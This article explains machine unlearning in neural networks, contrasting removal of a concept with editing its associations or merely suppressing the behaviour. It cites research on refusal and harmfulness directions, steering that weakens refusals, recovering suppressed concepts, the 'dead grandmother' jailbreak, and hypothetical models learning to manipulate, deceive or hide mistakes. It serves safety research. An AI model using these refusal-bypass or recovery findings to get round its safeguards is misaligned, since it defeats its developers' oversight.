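# Removing a capability or editing its associations: two aims of unlearning in neural networks

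## What does a neural network store, and what is unlearning?

Machine unlearning is a group of methods for changing a trained neural network to remove the influence of certain data, or to remove certain knowledge or behaviour. An engineer cannot simply delete a fact from a network, because everything the network has learned is stored in one large set of numbers, and each fact depends on many of them. The field began with requests to delete personal data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also use the term for attempts to remove dangerous knowledge or unwanted behaviour, such as manipulating users. For a behaviour like manipulation, a developer can try either to remove the model's ability to represent the concept at all or to keep the concept and change what it leads to.

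### Weights, activations and feature directions

Training sets a network's weights, which are numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from a particular input. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by weights, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs a new list. A model that reads "Paris" and then "London" uses the same weights both times but produces different activations.

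A list of *n* activations marks a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and networks seem to encode many concepts as directions in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. In the simplest account, the list of activations h is a sum, h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where each w is the feature direction of one concept and each x measures how strongly that concept is present.

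To find out whether a model represents a concept, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. A probe for French, for example, learns to separate French sentences from others using the activations for thousands of sentences. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses this limit, placing a successful probe near the bottom of a six-step scale of evidence and requiring an intervention for causal claims. One such intervention is steering, in which the researcher shifts the activations along a feature direction while the model runs and observes the output. In a case the paper reports, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the experimenters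 added a harmful intent to the questions, and rose to 93% when they steered against a single feature for refusal, though nobody measured what else the steering changed.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than *n* concepts in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that they trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, varying how rarely the features occurred. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged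 as a pentagon.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Shi et al., 2026) illustrates superposition with three colours stored in two dimensions. Red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart. If the input is pure red with strength 1, the reading along the red direction is 1, and the readings along green and blue are each −½. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes both false readings, so the recovery is exact. But if all three colours are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that input from a blank one. Superposition therefore works well when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

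Suppose an engineer tries to remove red by erasing everything that lies along the red direction. Green and blue both lean partly against red, so each loses a quarter of its squared length, and their remainders point in opposite directions. An input with equal parts of green and blue, which the network could register before the edit, now yields zero. This overlap between concepts' directions is called entanglement, and it is the basic reason clean deletion is hard. Better training cannot eliminate it. For *d* directions of unit length in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, are at least d(d − m)/m. For the three colours this minimum is 1.5, which the 120-degree layout exactly reaches.

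In a large network, the overlap between any two concepts can be slight, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy results. Some concepts also do not fit the picture of one direction each. Shi and colleagues describe work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle in two language models.

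Superposition also makes probes less reliable for showing that a concept is absent, because a linear probe can score poorly on a concept that the network still stores. If two rare features are stored as opposite directions along a single dimension, the best linear probe explains at most half of the variance of each, however rare they are, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly.

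### How a model gets its weights

Training runs in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the language model of the same name, lists pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large and varied body of text. For example, training raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) attributes the model's fluency and broad knowledge of the world to this stage.

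Midtraining is a newer word with no settled meaning. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as any phase between pretraining and the later training, usually with less data than pretraining and more than the later training. Its data are more specialised. A developer might mix computer code and worked algebra into the general text.

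Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as a request for a summary paired with a good summary. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, without an example answer to learn from. A program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The training stage that produced the target matters a good deal for unlearning. A habit from fine-tuning may trace back to a small dataset that the developer still has, whereas knowledge of chemistry comes in fragments from a vast number of pretraining documents, and nobody can list the ones that contributed.

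### Unlearning as deletion

Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015. They envisioned systems that could forget chosen data and anything derived from them. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues write that most of the early work responded to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a "right to be forgotten". If someone invokes that right after a company has trained a model on their data, deleting the database entry does not change the model.

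The surest way to remove the influence of some training data is to train a new model without it. The full training data is *D*, the examples to be removed are the forget set *S*, and the rest is the retain set. Retraining on the retain set produces the model that would have existed if *S* had never been used. This costs too much for a large model, so an unlearning method instead changes the existing weights, and it succeeds to the extent that the result matches the retrained model.

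Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Unlearning is therefore compared with retraining by the probability distributions of the weights they produce. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact standard, which requires the two distributions to be equal. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. A looser standard uses two tolerances, ε and δ, from differential privacy, the mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a computation. For every set of possible weights, the probability that unlearning ends in that set may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped.

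By this standard, a model may unlearn an example and still classify it correctly. A model that never saw a particular correctly labelled cat picture would still recognise the cat because it learned from other cat pictures, so a perfect deletion changes almost nothing. But if the picture was mislabelled "chair", a model gives that answer only if it has memorised the example, and a perfect deletion removes the answer. Unlearning has to remove only the *extra* knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

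### The 2026 dispute over the word

The term now covers much more. Triantafillou and colleagues list toxic language, the *Harry Potter* books, the styles of particular artists, backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data) and knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Many of these requests have no forget set in the original sense. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or skill may derive from records that nobody can identify, which leaves no obvious dataset to retrain on.

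Triantafillou and colleagues propose using *untraining* for the older problem of undoing the influence of only the given examples, and keeping *unlearning* for removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. Let S^full be all the training examples that show the behaviour, and *S* the few that the developer has collected. Formally, the reference model for untraining is one trained without *S*, while the reference model for unlearning is one trained without S^full. In their example, the dataset contains circles, stars and other shapes, and the forget set *S* contains two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the training data, but it misclassifies the star because there were few stars. After unlearning, it misclassifies every circle and star.

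These goals can require very different changes to a model. A model trained with differential privacy retains hardly anything specific to any single example, so untraining one example requires no change. Unlearning the behaviour that the example demonstrates would still require a large one. Methods made for one goal can also fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed catastrophically when the experimenters had found only part of the corruption. The usual privacy test can be misleading as a measure of unlearning, because it checks whether an attacker can tell that the forget set was in the training data. A model can pass this test while keeping everything it learned from similar examples.

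Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, want to restrict the word further, and in the opposite direction, so that "machine unlearning" means only the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, judged against the retrained model. In their terms, making the forbidden answer less likely is suppression, scrambling the internal representation is obfuscation, overwriting a fact is editing, and training a model to decline is refusal. They accept these methods as such, but object that each depends on a policy that cannot be determined from the training data. If a model is to forget how to help with bombs, someone has to decide whether it should withhold only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of general chemistry as well.

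They also fear that the loose usage leads people to reward the wrong thing. WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, counts lower accuracy on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as success, which in their terms measures the suppression of a capability. A company might have trained its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a rival's system, and now have to make the model unlearn it. If the model refuses the problems in that dataset, it passes a simple test but may keep all the general mathematical skill it gained from them. A model retrained without the data might lack that skill, in which case real unlearning would have to remove it too.

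The obvious objection is that retraining a frontier model just to evaluate a deletion is too expensive for anyone to do. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes for the retrained model, such as the last version saved before the disputed data was added, provided that authors name the substitute. They would even tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour" tied each claim to a specific test.

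One paper would therefore use "unlearning" on its own to mean removing concepts and the other to mean deleting data, so a reader who sees the word in a title still has to check which is meant. The case for separating the two goals seems much stronger than the case for either label. Xu and colleagues keep "unlearning" as a broad term and sort the interventions under it. In their scheme, behavioural suppression blocks an output but may leave the underlying influence recoverable, knowledge editing replaces one association with another, and parametric unlearning changes the weights to remove the target, though its success still has to be proved.

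### A private record and a weapon

When a patient asks for the deletion of a hospital record that ended up in the training data, the record is the forget set. A model retrained without it cannot state the diagnosis unless the diagnosis also appeared elsewhere in the training data. If a newspaper printed it, the retrained model may still state it, and this is not a failure by the deletion standard, though the patient might disagree. Otherwise the standard fits the request well, and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes privacy as the most viable use of unlearning.

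Now suppose a developer wants a model that cannot help synthesize a chemical weapon. The developer gathers every training document that describes the procedure and obtains a model identical to one that never saw them. That model may still be able to help, because it keeps its general knowledge of chemistry, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless pieces of knowledge that remain. The broader definition from Triantafillou and colleagues narrows the gap between deleting the documents and removing the capability, but does not close it, since a chemistry textbook is not an example of weapon-making and would stay in the training data. They concede that general capabilities may have no natural set of examples whose absence would define success.

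The developer could enlarge the forget set until the model loses the chemistry too, but that would make it less useful to every student and chemist who uses it. Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues note that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them in new code. For some purposes, then, a developer has reason to keep the dangerous concept and change only its consequences, and a comparison with a retrained model cannot show when that is preferable.

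## What separates removing a concept from editing its associations?

Both aims are easier to define if we treat a network as having two parts, an encoder that computes concepts from the input and readouts that turn those concepts into behaviour. A chatbot's encoder might detect that somebody in a conversation is creating false urgency. One readout could use that information to warn the user, and another to write a pushy sales message. The division is a simplification, since every layer of a real network uses the previous layer's output and produces input for the next.

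Removal changes the model so that no readout can recover the concept from the activations, whatever the prompt. Association editing leaves the concept readable but changes how it affects behaviour. Suppression stops the behaviour under ordinary prompts but leaves both the concept and its link to the behaviour in place. A developer who checks only whether the behaviour has stopped cannot tell which of these has happened.

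### A model with two concepts

Suppose the encoder produces two numbers. The first, *m*, is 1 when a conversation involves manipulation and 0 otherwise. The second, *t*, is 1 when the topic is finance and 0 otherwise. One readout makes the model flag manipulation if 2m − 1 is above 0. Another makes the model manipulate the user if 3m + t − 2 is above 0. In a conversation about a pension that involves manipulation, *m* and *t* are both 1, so the scores are 1 and 2, and the model both flags manipulation and manipulates the user.

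Removal fixes *m* at 0, and both scores fall to −1. The model stops manipulating, but it can also no longer warn a user about a fraudster. An association edit instead changes the weight from 3 to −3. The scores are then 1 and −4, so the model still detects manipulation but no longer engages in it.

A developer could also lower the constant in the second readout from −2 to −5, which gives scores of 1 and −1. In this conversation the result looks just like the association edit. But if an unusual prompt, such as an elaborate role play, raises *m* to 2, the manipulation score becomes 6 + 1 − 5 = 2 and the behaviour returns. In the model with the edited weight, the same prompt lowers the score to −7, because a higher *m* now reduces the manipulation score. Lowering the constant is suppression, because it raises the threshold for the behaviour while the concept still increases the score.

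| Change to the model | Detection score | Manipulation score | Manipulation score if a prompt raises *m* to 2 | What brings the manipulation back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 5 | |
| Removal: *m* fixed at 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Relearning the encoder for *m* |
| Association edit: weight 3 becomes −3 | 1 | −4 | −7 | Moving that weight past 1 |
| Suppression: constant −2 becomes −5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Moving the constant past −4, or a strong enough prompt |

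The last column shows the drawback of keeping the concept, which is that the edit is easier to undo. Someone can reverse the association edit by moving one weight past 1, or past 2 if the behaviour is to return on topics other than finance. Undoing the removal requires the encoder to relearn which of the many things people say amount to manipulation. Someone could still force the output on after a removal by raising the constant past −1, but this would create a new, cruder behaviour in which the model manipulates in every conversation about finance, whether or not the situation calls for it.

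The developer could set the weight to 0 instead of −3. Manipulation would then have no influence on the second readout, and the score in the pension conversation would be −1. This edit is gentler, but the behaviour would return after the weight moved only 1 unit, compared with 4 units from −3. In a real network, a link between a concept and a behaviour runs through many weights, so the example shows only the direction of the trade-off, not its size.

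### When the two concepts overlap

So far *m* and *t* have been separate numbers, which an engineer can change one at a time. In superposition they are directions in a shared space, and the directions may overlap. Suppose the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The finance vector, with length 1, then has a component of 0.6 along the manipulation direction. Projecting out manipulation erases everything along its direction, including that component. By Pythagoras, the finance vector shrinks to √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 of its length.

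The remaining finance vector also points in a different direction, so a readout along the old finance direction receives only 0.64 of its former signal. A readout at right angles to the manipulation direction keeps its full signal, but in a crowded space few readouts can be at right angles to every concept an engineer might want to erase.

An engineer can delete manipulation and leave finance exactly as it was by using a slanted projection, but this projection stretches some other vectors. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that if the cosine between two concepts' directions is ρ, any linear map that deletes one and preserves the other must amplify some vector by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 for a cosine of 0.99. If the two concepts lie in exactly opposite directions, no linear map can delete one and keep the other.

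An edit to one readout does not change the activations, so detection and every other readout receive the same input as before. Overlap between the manipulation and finance directions can still cause side effects, but only in the behaviour that the edited readout controls. Subtracting six times the manipulation direction from the second readout changes the weight on *m* from 3 to −3, as intended, but it also changes the finance weight, on *t*, from 1 to −2.6. An edit that compensates for the overlap keeps the finance weight at 1.

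Samanta and colleagues compared the two kinds of intervention in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. These autoencoders compressed 16 features into four numbers, with each feature present in a tenth of the inputs. The researchers placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions, and scored the detection of B on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Erasing B's direction in 30 of these models lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.50 and more than doubled the average error in reconstructing A. Training the readout to keep B's output near zero also lowered the score to 0.50, but it left A's error unchanged because the researchers had frozen the encoder and A had its own readout.

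### A silent output

All 100 models in one set still responded to B after the suppression. Its presence raised its own score, but training had kept that score below zero, so the output function set it to zero. Restoring one number per model, the constant in B's readout, to its value before the suppression raised detection from 0.51 to 0.82. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored readout caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. This partial recovery required a saved copy of the earlier constant, which an outside attacker would not normally have.

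Another intervention, taking the absolute value of the hidden score, failed to recover B. It made B's output larger, as one might expect of a recovered feature, but the output was now stronger for inputs with only A than for inputs with only B. Detection on mixed inputs was 0.16, far worse than guessing. Showing that a suppressed concept has been recovered therefore requires testing inputs without the concept as well as inputs with it.

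A small output can also be misleading. In models with a smoother output function, which shrinks negative scores without cutting them off at zero, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007. Detection stayed at 0.85 because the tiny outputs were still in the right order.

Suppression went deeper when the experimenters let the encoder learn at the same rate as the readouts. The length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the constant no longer helped, and a linear probe of the activations did barely better than chance. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.72, down from 0.93 before the suppression, so the concept was faint but not removed. It was also fragile, since a little random noise in the activations reduced that probe's score to chance.

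B's vector also shrank without a penalty on B. When Samanta and colleagues took models with a suppressed B and trained only the other 15 outputs, the vector shrank to 0.0025. In their explanation, B shares space with the other features and disturbs their reconstruction without helping it, so training reduces the disturbance. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its vector kept its full length. If larger networks behave similarly, a developer who wants to keep a concept readable while training on other things would probably have to include a task that needs it. The researchers caution, though, that their small synthetic models do not establish that unlearning in language models works the same way.

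A method's name is a poor guide to its outcome. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, divides methods into those intended to remove information, mostly by changing the weights, and those intended to suppress it, which may act on the prompt, the activations or the output probabilities. But a method intended for removal may only suppress the information. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by locating internal features specific to the forgotten class and steering along them. For most of the methods, this restored the forgotten information at high rates.

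### Three kinds of association

The link from *m* to manipulating connects a concept to a behaviour. Language models also have links between facts and links between dispositions, and editing a link means something different in each case.

A fact link connects a subject to an attribute, such as the Eiffel Tower to Paris. If an engineer changes the link so that the model places the tower in Rome, the model still has the concepts of the tower, Paris and Rome. According to earlier work summarised in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), information about the subject is strongest in the early layers and information about the object in the early to middle layers, while the last token of the sentence matters most in the middle to late layers. Fact links also depend on one another. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to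 forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Changing only the first statement leaves the model with inconsistent claims.

A trait link connects one disposition to another, so training that strengthens the first also strengthens the second. Suppose a developer trains a model to flatter users, and the model also becomes more likely to hide its own mistakes, even though no training example showed this. This could happen if both behaviours draw on a shared feature, something like eagerness to please. Editing this association would let the developer train the model to flatter without making it more likely to hide mistakes. Trait links are harder to observe than fact links, because testing one requires comparing the model before and after training, whereas a single question about the Eiffel Tower can test a fact link.

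A link from a concept to a behaviour determines what the model does when the concept is active. This link is easy to confuse with knowledge of the concept, as an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, illustrates. David James, in *All of David James's Comments + Replies*, asked how a model could stay ignorant of deception, even if developers removed every trace of it from the training data. Alex Turner replied that his argument did not depend on such ignorance. He was concerned that training a model on text that says AI deceives might make the model deceive, which he offered as a possibility and not as a result. If he is right, a developer could leave every spy novel and account of a fraud trial in the training data and still try to weaken the link between being an AI and deceiving people.

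A method that works on one target may do little to another. Atil and colleagues first tried to reduce toxic language with the training objective they used against dangerous knowledge, and toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then trained probes for toxicity at several layers and found that its direction changes a good deal between layers. Targeting a separate direction in each of nine layers reduced toxicity by 6–24% in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This supports their view that unlearning is a family of problems. But toxicity differs from dangerous knowledge in more than one way, so the comparison does not show that the kind of association caused the different results.

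The toxicity method of Atil and colleagues is also closer to removal than to association editing. It pushes the activations for toxic text to right angles with the directions that the probes found, which makes toxicity harder to detect in the activations. They mainly measured the toxicity of the models' output and the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Neither measure shows whether a model could still recognise an insult, which would matter to a company using it to moderate a forum. By contrast, earlier work that they cite found that training on human preferences bypassed the internal vectors behind toxic language but left them in place.

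### Facts, tendencies and the reply about dishonesty

The AI researcher Stephen Casper drew an early version of this distinction in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. He at first divided the targets of unlearning into facts and tendencies. Facts are specific bits of knowledge, such as the ingredients and steps for making a weapon of terror, while tendencies are types of behaviour, such as being dishonest or manipulative. He used the division in a broader argument that models in high-stakes uses should have only the capabilities their work requires.

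A reader, Thomas Kwa, objected that some capabilities fit neither type. He wrote that GPT-4's knowledge of coding is more than a list of facts, yet it seems possible to remove it. Casper agreed and added skills to the list of types. He observed that research on editing models had mostly concerned facts, while research on editing activations had mostly concerned tendencies, and he knew of little work on editing skills.

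In reply to the example of dishonesty, the commenter RogerDearnaley said that models would ideally lose the tendency to be dishonest but still understand what dishonesty and manipulation are, and still be able to notice when a human is being dishonest. He mentioned the "dead grandmother" jailbreaks, in which a user asks for forbidden instructions by pretending that a late grandmother used to recite them. A model with no concept of manipulation would be an easy target for this. Another commenter, MiguelDev, compared a model that has learned only harmless information to a rabbit that can't protect itself from predators.

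In terms of the worked example, RogerDearnaley was asking to change the second readout while leaving *m* and the first readout as they are. In a later comment, he described recognising deceit and deceiving others as separate but overlapping skills. He could not see how to filter training data to damage a model's ability to deceive without risking its ability to recognise deceit, though he thought some unlearning techniques might do this.

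In the toy model, the two readouts share only *m*, so an edit can separate them perfectly. But lying and detecting lies have more in common. A person who lies well has to predict which claims a listener will find suspicious, and a person who detects lies uses much of the same knowledge. If this is also true of a model, an association edit can change whether the model sets out to deceive, but much of its skill at deceiving will remain, because detecting lies depends on it too.

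### A recipe is a set of links

The two aims are harder to separate for a dangerous recipe than for manipulation. Suppose a recipe for a toxin combines a few ordinary substances in a certain order at certain temperatures. Engineers have good reason to keep the concept of each substance in the model, since students and cooks ask about them. The recipe is a set of factual links between these concepts, such as which substances go together and which step follows another. An engineer who deletes the recipe and spares the ingredients has therefore edited associations between concepts that the model still represents. Yet most people would call this removal, because the model can no longer give the recipe.

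The same problem arises with manipulation one layer earlier. Perhaps the encoder computes *m* from two simpler concepts, flattery and a hidden motive, each of which is 0 or 1, and sets *m* to 1 if their sum is above 1.5. The engineer removes *m* by changing the weights that lead to it from flattery and the hidden motive. This removes *m* but only edits the associations of the two simpler concepts. Both survive, so later training could combine them again. This is one reason relearning the encoder for *m* might take much less effort than learning it the first time.

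The distinction is more than verbal, even if every concept is a bundle of associations between simpler ones, because the two aims lead to different predictions once a developer has named a target. After the removal of *m*, every probe for manipulation fails and the model no longer warns about the fraudster, whereas the probes and the warning still work after the association edit. But the definitions don't determine the target, and what counts as success depends on the level at which the developer describes it.

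At the lowest level, the target is the wording. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) gives the example that Stephen King was born in 1947, a fact people can express in many ways. Unlearning methods often train on only one format, and many lower the probability of particular sequences of tokens, so a question worded differently may still get the answer. At the next level, the target is a whole subject. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget Stephen King might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations.

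The boundary is even harder to draw for a general concept. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, consider an image generator that has to forget Spiderman. The training data may still contain photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween after the developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form would remove him, but also most of what makes the generator useful. They treat "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" as the same kind of concept.

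Some unlearning methods rely on the concept they are meant to remove. An output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, as Bogen and colleagues note, so the complete system keeps the concept even if the generator loses it. The recogniser may also be inside the model. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. A commenter under the post *distillation robustifies unlearning* described its effect as roughly "if looks like harmful, then produce noise". If that description is right, the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, and RMU has changed only how it responds.

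A user can also supply knowledge that was removed from the weights, for example by pasting in several research papers and asking the model to work out the missing procedure. Casper wants a model without bioterror capabilities to fail at this too, though he would probably allow it to look up what the papers say and draw simple inferences. Cutting the associations in one recipe would not be enough. The developer would have to remove the skill of devising such procedures, which would also remove more ordinary biology knowledge.

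A developer choosing between the aims can ask whether recognition is itself dangerous. Casper would count it as a bad sign if a probe could tell from the model's activations whether a described procedure for making a bioweapon would work. Someone with access to the probe's output could keep proposing procedures until it indicated that one would work. For a weapon, the developer therefore wants to remove recognition as well, and association editing is the wrong aim. For manipulation, the developer usually wants to keep recognition, although a user could misuse it in a similar way by asking the model which of ten sales letters is the most manipulative and sending that one.

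## Do networks store a concept apart from what they do with it?

In the worked example, a developer could edit one readout without changing the other because both used a single number that represented manipulation. Association editing requires real networks to have a similar structure. Refusal is a convenient test case because a chatbot that declines a request may have represented it as harmful, or may only be producing a stock apology in response to certain words.

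### Harmfulness and refusal

Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal, and several later papers assumed that this direction was also the model's concept of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Chat software puts each request into a template, which adds a few fixed markers between the request and the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker. The model has access to the whole request at both positions. They became interested in the difference after noticing that refusals depended heavily on the closing markers, as if the reply were determined only while the model processed them.

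To find out what each position encodes, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model had refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it had answered. They then scored any new activation vector h by which average it resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

The requests a model handles wrongly show whether a position encodes harm or refusal. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless finance question. This question should score negative at a position that encodes harm and positive at one that encodes refusal. At the end of the request, the scores for mishandled requests mostly matched whether the request was actually harmful, in all three models. At the final marker, the scores matched how the model had responded, although in Llama 2 they did so only in the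 later layers.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at the end of the request. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average for accepted requests from the average for refused ones, at the final marker. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them. At the best layer in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in 94% of cases and the refusal direction in 100%. In the other two models the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect.

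That experiment cannot show whether the two directions have different roles, because both produce refusals. So the researchers designed a reply inversion task, in which a model that judges a request harmful should reply with an agreeable word. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, a model should answer "No" to a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 start answering "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave consistent results.

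This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement and that the refusal direction acts mainly on its reply. The refusal direction may still carry some information about harm, since a strong pull towards "No" could hide a weak effect on the judgement. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers steered with the harmfulness direction only on the tokens before the added question but applied the refusal direction to the whole input. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when confined to the request.

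Harmfulness was also less unified than refusal. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, against 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. In the inversion task, subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence from requests of that kind changed every answer to "No". Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed 32% of the answers to "No", and subtracting an average over all categories changed 52%. A developer who wanted to edit the link between harmfulness and refusal would therefore have to address several related concepts that lead to much the same response.

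### A guard built on the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues also found that some attacks on chat models lower only the refusal signal, while others lower the harmfulness signal too. When the harmfulness signal remains, a developer can use it to detect harmful requests, and the researchers built a detector called Latent Guard to do this. It averages the score s over all layers at the end of the request and flags the request if the average is above zero. Setting it up takes about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It needs no second model because the chat model already computes the activations. The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The table gives the accuracy of both on requests that the chat models had handled wrongly.

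| Chat model | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

In Llama 2, the internal signal was correct for nearly every request that the model handled wrongly. In Qwen2, it was correct for only 54.6% of the harmful requests that the model accepted. For the rest, the model seems not to have represented the harm, unless zero is a poor threshold for the signal, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is possible. So the separation between concept and response explains only some of these failures.

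In a further experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept other harmful requests too, but its harmfulness signal for them hardly changed. This looks like an association edit, though one that made the model more compliant with harmful requests, because training changed how the model responded to harm and left its recognition of harm in place.

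Latent Guard did worse on unfamiliar material. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 39.5% of the hateful texts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 74.7%. Adding a few examples from the same category raised the Qwen2 version's rate to 91.9%. The model evidently held information about this kind of harm that Latent Guard missed with only the original 200 examples, as one would expect if each kind of harm has its own direction. Zhao and colleagues call their study an existence proof and did not test larger models.

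### Toxic language after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) had found a related separation in GPT-2 medium, a small and by then old language model. They were studying how direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a model less toxic. DPO trains on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

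Part of each layer in such a model consists of neurons that each have two vectors. If x is the list of activations that enters, the neurons together add

σ(x·k₁)v₁ + σ(x·k₂)v₂ + …

to it, where σ is a simple non-linear function. The key vector k determines which inputs make the neuron fire, and the value vector v is what the neuron then adds. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that separated toxic from harmless online comments with 94% accuracy, and looked for the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of them from the activations in the last layer reduced the toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale where 1 is the most toxic. DPO, with 24,576 pairs of texts, reduced it to 0.208.

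The toxic value vectors were still there after DPO, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many tiny changes in the earlier layers had added up to a shift in the activations away from the keys of the toxic neurons, so these neurons fired less often. A small adjustment to the weights that reversed this effect returned toxicity to 0.458. DPO had therefore suppressed the behaviour without removing the vectors that produced it. But these vectors were a means of *writing* toxic text, so their survival is weak evidence about whether the model could still recognise it.

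Yang, Sondej and colleagues later revised this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO works mainly by quieting the toxic neurons, this change alone should produce most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Changing the 256 neurons closest to the probe's direction produced 23.9% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% or less in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

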